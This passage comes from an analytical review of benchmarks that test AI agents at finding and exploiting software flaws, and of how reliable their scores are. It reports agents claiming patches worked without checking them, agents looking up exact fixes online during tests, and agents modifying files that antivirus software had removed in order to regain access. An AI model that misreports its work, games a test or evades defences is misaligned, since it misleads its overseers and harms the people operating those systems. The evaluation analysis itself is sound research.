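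That score counts any flaw the agent found and repaired. Only 22.2 percent of tasks ended with a patch that also fixed the flaw the researchers had built the task around. An old version of a project may contain several flaws that later patches removed, so finding one of them is easier than finding a flaw in the current version.

The paper is inconsistent about what the agents knew. Shi and colleagues write that they withheld all information about the flaw, but their account of a typical successful run starts with the agent reading a description of it. The agents' low rate of finding the intended flaw suggests that they had no description, because one would have led them to it more often.

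SEC-bench Pro has 344 flaws, 137 in the Linux kernel and 207 in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is given the source files to examine, the class of flaw and the type of error to cause. This helps considerably with the search, but the agent still has to work out the exact cause and how to trigger it. GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded on 201 flaws, or 58.4 percent, with a limit of 90 minutes each.

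Its success rate was 77 percent on Linux but 46 percent on the browser engines. Lee and colleagues explain that a program can send requests directly to the kernel, whereas an attack on a JavaScript engine must first get the engine into a particular internal state. The project also found two previously unreported flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google.

AgentCyberRange is the closest of the three to HPTSA's task. At its hardest level, the agent gets a website address and a standard set of attack tools. The 15 applications contain 110 flaws, of which 56 were public, 18 undisclosed and 36 planted by the researchers. GPT-5.5 in Codex exploited 16.1 percent of the flaws in an average attempt. It scored 31.7 percent in the eight simulated networks, where agents start from one machine and try to take over others.

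Scores on these benchmarks are not comparable. An agent passes a CyberGym-E2E task by finding any one flaw, whatever its origin, but it would have to exploit every flaw on the researchers' list to score 100 percent on AgentCyberRange's websites.

Lee and colleagues also mention ZeroDayBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests how well agents can defend software against "unseen zero-day vulnerabilities". They say it uses real, hand-prepared cases from the CVE list. The original CVE entries may be in a model's training data, so a listed flaw can be unseen only if the testers alter it or move it into different code.

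None of the three benchmarks in the table compares a team with a single agent on the same model and budget. Shi and colleagues compared two scaffolds on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 10.6 percent in Claude Code and 5.4 percent in OpenHands. They attribute the difference to OpenHands filling the context window with entire files. They suggest using specialised sub-agents to fix some failures, but did not test any.

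Liu and colleagues ran PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, only on network cases that every other agent had failed. It failed them too, and the researchers conclude that a specialised scaffold does little to overcome the main difficulties. But the result does not show how PentestGPT-V2 would have done on the other cases.

SEC-bench Pro provides some evidence for using varied agents. In SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 46 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 29. Only 20 tasks were common to both, so together they solved 55. On Linux, Codex solved nearly everything that Claude Code did, so combining them added little. Part of the gain in SpiderMonkey must come from the extra attempts, as with the four scaffolds on CyberGym.

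### What a hint is worth

AgentCyberRange measures how much hints help by repeating its tasks with more information. Telling agents which addresses on a website were vulnerable raised their success rates by up to 22 percentage points. Also telling them the class of each flaw produced smaller and less consistent gains. With both hints, GPT-5.5 scored 33.0 percent, about double its score without them.

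GPT-5.5 exploited 35 percent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail because they never reach the vulnerable page. HPTSA failed on alf.io for the same reason. A test that gives the agent that page's address removes this difficulty.

Smaller hints can also help agents find flaws. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to find 50 known memory leaks, places where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Codex found 68 percent and Claude Code found 80 percent. When the researchers gave the agents a list of the functions that each project uses to reserve and release memory, the scores rose to 90 and 96 percent. The list did not show where the leaks were, but it saved the agents from searching through files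 with thousands of lines.

An exploit that works from an administrator account may fail from an ordinary one. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, the researchers ran every Linux exploit with full administrator rights, even when an ordinary user could exploit the flaw. They later reran GPT-5.5's 73 successful exploits of such flaws from an ordinary account, and 49 no longer worked. In new runs that required an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 exploited 78 of the 98 flaws in this group, so it was evidently capable of the harder task that the early runs had not required.

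The same question applies to the accounts HPTSA was given, but its published results do not include a run without them. The benefit of source code is clearer, since having it doubled the validation rate in the 600-run study.

### Crash signals, retries and defenders

When an input crashes the program, the agent knows at once that the input had an effect, so it can keep changing the input until it works without judging whether a suspicion is right. This suits memory errors, but Shi and colleagues point out that many web flaws, logic errors and timing errors do not cause such crashes. In failed runs, they also saw agents claim that a patch worked without checking it. Without an automatic test, a person would have to catch those claims.

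Feedback on a failed attempt also helps. The same researchers gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed. This raised Opus 4.5's overall score from 34.1 to 41.2 percent and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6 to 15.4 percent. An attacker on a live server has only the server's responses to learn from.

Retries have a larger effect on AgentCyberRange. GPT-5.5 exploited an average of 16.1 percent of the web flaws per attempt, but 28.2 percent in at least one of three attempts. The paper labels both figures "Pass@3", although the first matches Chen and colleagues' definition of pass@1. The reported counts imply that GPT-5.5 exploited 14 flaws in only one attempt, 12 in two and five in all three.

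On a live system, a failed attempt may alert someone. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success. Three free attempts then succeed at least once 49 percent of the time. If each failure also has a 50 percent chance of getting the attacker shut out, the chance of success within three attempts is

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) × 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5)² × 0.2 ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent. A good pass@k score is therefore less alarming when the defenders notice failures, provided they also act on them.

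Some of AgentCyberRange's networks include antivirus software, decoy services that record intruders, or a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. When the antivirus software removed a file, agents sometimes altered it and soon regained access. They also repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. The networks differ in layout as well as defences, so comparing their scores does not show how much the defences reduced the agents' success.

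### One flawed component in a hundred

Every target in the 600-run study had a flaw, so the study could record wrong answers about flawed programs but could not measure how often an agent raises a false alarm about a sound one. Most parts of a real codebase are sound, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false reports than real ones.

Suppose a system checks 10,000 components, of which 100 are flawed. It detects 64 percent of the flaws, the score of the best team in that study, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound components. The 5 percent is an assumption, because the study has no sound targets on which to measure it. The system reports 64 real flaws and 495 false ones (5 percent of 9,900), so the share of its reports that are right is

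64 / (64 + 495) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. A person checking the reports would discard eight for every one that was real. For half the reports to be right, the system could flag only about 0.65 percent of sound components.

Published false-alarm rates are often well above 5 percent. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15 to 46 percent of sound functions (small, self-contained pieces of code). The paper argues for models specialised in security, and its own specialised model did best, with a rate of 9.7 percent.

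That model's reports were right 90.4 percent of the time, but the published figures imply that about half the samples were flawed and that the model detected about 84 percent of the flaws. If one function in 100 were flawed, and the model still detected the same share of flaws and wrongly flagged the same share of sound functions, only 8 percent of its reports would be right, because it would be examining far more sound code.

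Results from real projects are similarly poor. Li and colleagues ran 11 tools, including coding agents and conventional scanners, on 24 active projects or parts of projects. They classed 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, or 92 percent, as false. Codex, one of the tools under test, supplied most of these labels, and people checked only a sample. The share of false warnings varied widely between tools, and the lowest overall rates were 9 percent for C and C++ and 32 percent for Java.

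A good test of each suspected flaw can greatly increase the share of reports that are right. In the WordPress search, testing in a real browser removed more than 80 percent of the false reports. If a similar test removed 80 percent of the 495 false reports here and kept all 64 real ones, 39 percent of the remaining reports would be right. A system that reports only working exploits could be right even more often, but it would miss real flaws it could not exploit.

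### How training data can contain a "new" flaw

A flaw catalogued after a model's training data ended may still not be new to the model, because information about a flaw can become public before its catalogue entry does. MONAI Label's fix, for example, became public about a month before the advisory. A model whose training data ended between those two dates could have been trained on the fix, but a tester going by the advisory would count the flaw as new.

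The code change in a patch may be enough to reveal the flaw. Notes that accompany the fix can also describe the problem in plain words without calling it a vulnerability or giving a CVE number. A search of the training data for the CVE number would miss both the patch and the notes.

A model may also have seen a similar bug in training. Programmers copy code between projects, and a mistake can survive in one copy after someone has corrected it in another. Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in GhostScript by working from an earlier fix in the project's history, and a model could do the same with a fix it remembered. Human experts also learn from old bugs, so this is a real skill, but success of this kind is weaker evidence that a model can find an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

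Shi and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing scores on flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff date. Opus 4.5 scored 19.4 percent on the older flaws and 18.8 percent on the newer ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.7 and 13.0 percent. The researchers found neither difference statistically significant and conclude that memorisation had no significant effect.

The result for Opus is reassuring, but the one for GPT-5.2 is inconclusive. The reported percentages and significance tests for GPT-5.2 are consistent with about six successes on 46 newer flaws, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of roughly 6 to 26 percent. Its true success rate on newer flaws could be as high as its rate on older ones, or less than a third of that rate. The researchers also sorted the flaws by disclosure date, so they may have counted some flaws as new even though the fixes were already public.

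A cutoff date also does not stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test. In early SEC-bench Pro runs with internet access, agents opened the exact fix for one Linux flaw, downloaded the patch for another, and retrieved a program that triggered a third. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in the final runs without internet access. The researchers also changed the account rules and grading between the two sets of runs, so the drop of 16 does not measure the effect of internet access alone.

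Planted flaws and searches of current software better protect against the model having seen the answers in training. Planted flaws work only until the testers publish them, because later models may then train on the answers.

### Why a test may understate ability

Tests can also make agents look weaker than they are, most clearly by limiting their budgets. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.9 percent with the $10 limit and 62.6 percent without it, close to GPT-5.4's 65.9 percent. The lower score partly reflects the model's high price. An attacker who expected to gain more than $10 from a flaw would have no reason to stop at that limit.

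Time limits have a similar effect. In SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved 31 percent of all tasks but about 73 percent of those it finished in time. More time would probably not bring its overall score to 73 percent, because agents tend to finish easier tasks sooner. AgentCyberRange allows only 150 steps per website, or about 20 per listed flaw.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on the first 615 tasks in CyberGym-E2E, at 22.6 percent. With newer models and the full set of 920 tasks, the best score was 65.9 percent under the same limits. The additional tasks may explain some of the change, but GPT-5.4 also did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which had scored 20.7 percent. None of the three benchmarks has a result for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model.

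Refusals lower scores without showing that a model lacks ability. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because, with their type of access, safeguards blocked newer Claude models from the tasks. Liu and colleagues left out 12 network trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so their score for that model covers only the trials it did not refuse. Someone with access to a version without these safeguards might get better results.

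Graders can reject successful exploits as well as accept false ones. CyberGym's rule requires that the patched program not crash. When Lee and colleagues applied a similar rule to their own results, it rejected 204 of the 464 successes that manual review had confirmed. Sometimes the patch had left a related crash that the same input could still trigger, and sometimes the patched program stopped with a harmless error. The problem was worse for strong agents. For example, the rule rejected 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 successes on Linux.

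On V8, only 23 of Opus 4.6's 42 crashes came from the intended flaw, so counting every crash as a success would have overstated its results. The researchers instead had a language model compare the crash reports from the vulnerable, patched and latest versions. Its judgments closely matched their manual review, but it missed 13 of the 464 successes and accepted four false ones.

Scoring agents against a fixed list of flaws can also miss the most interesting results. AgentCyberRange credits an agent only if it attacks an address on the researchers' list. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a widely used program for generating content with AI, that could let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Liu and colleagues confirmed the flaw by hand, but it did not count toward the model's score.
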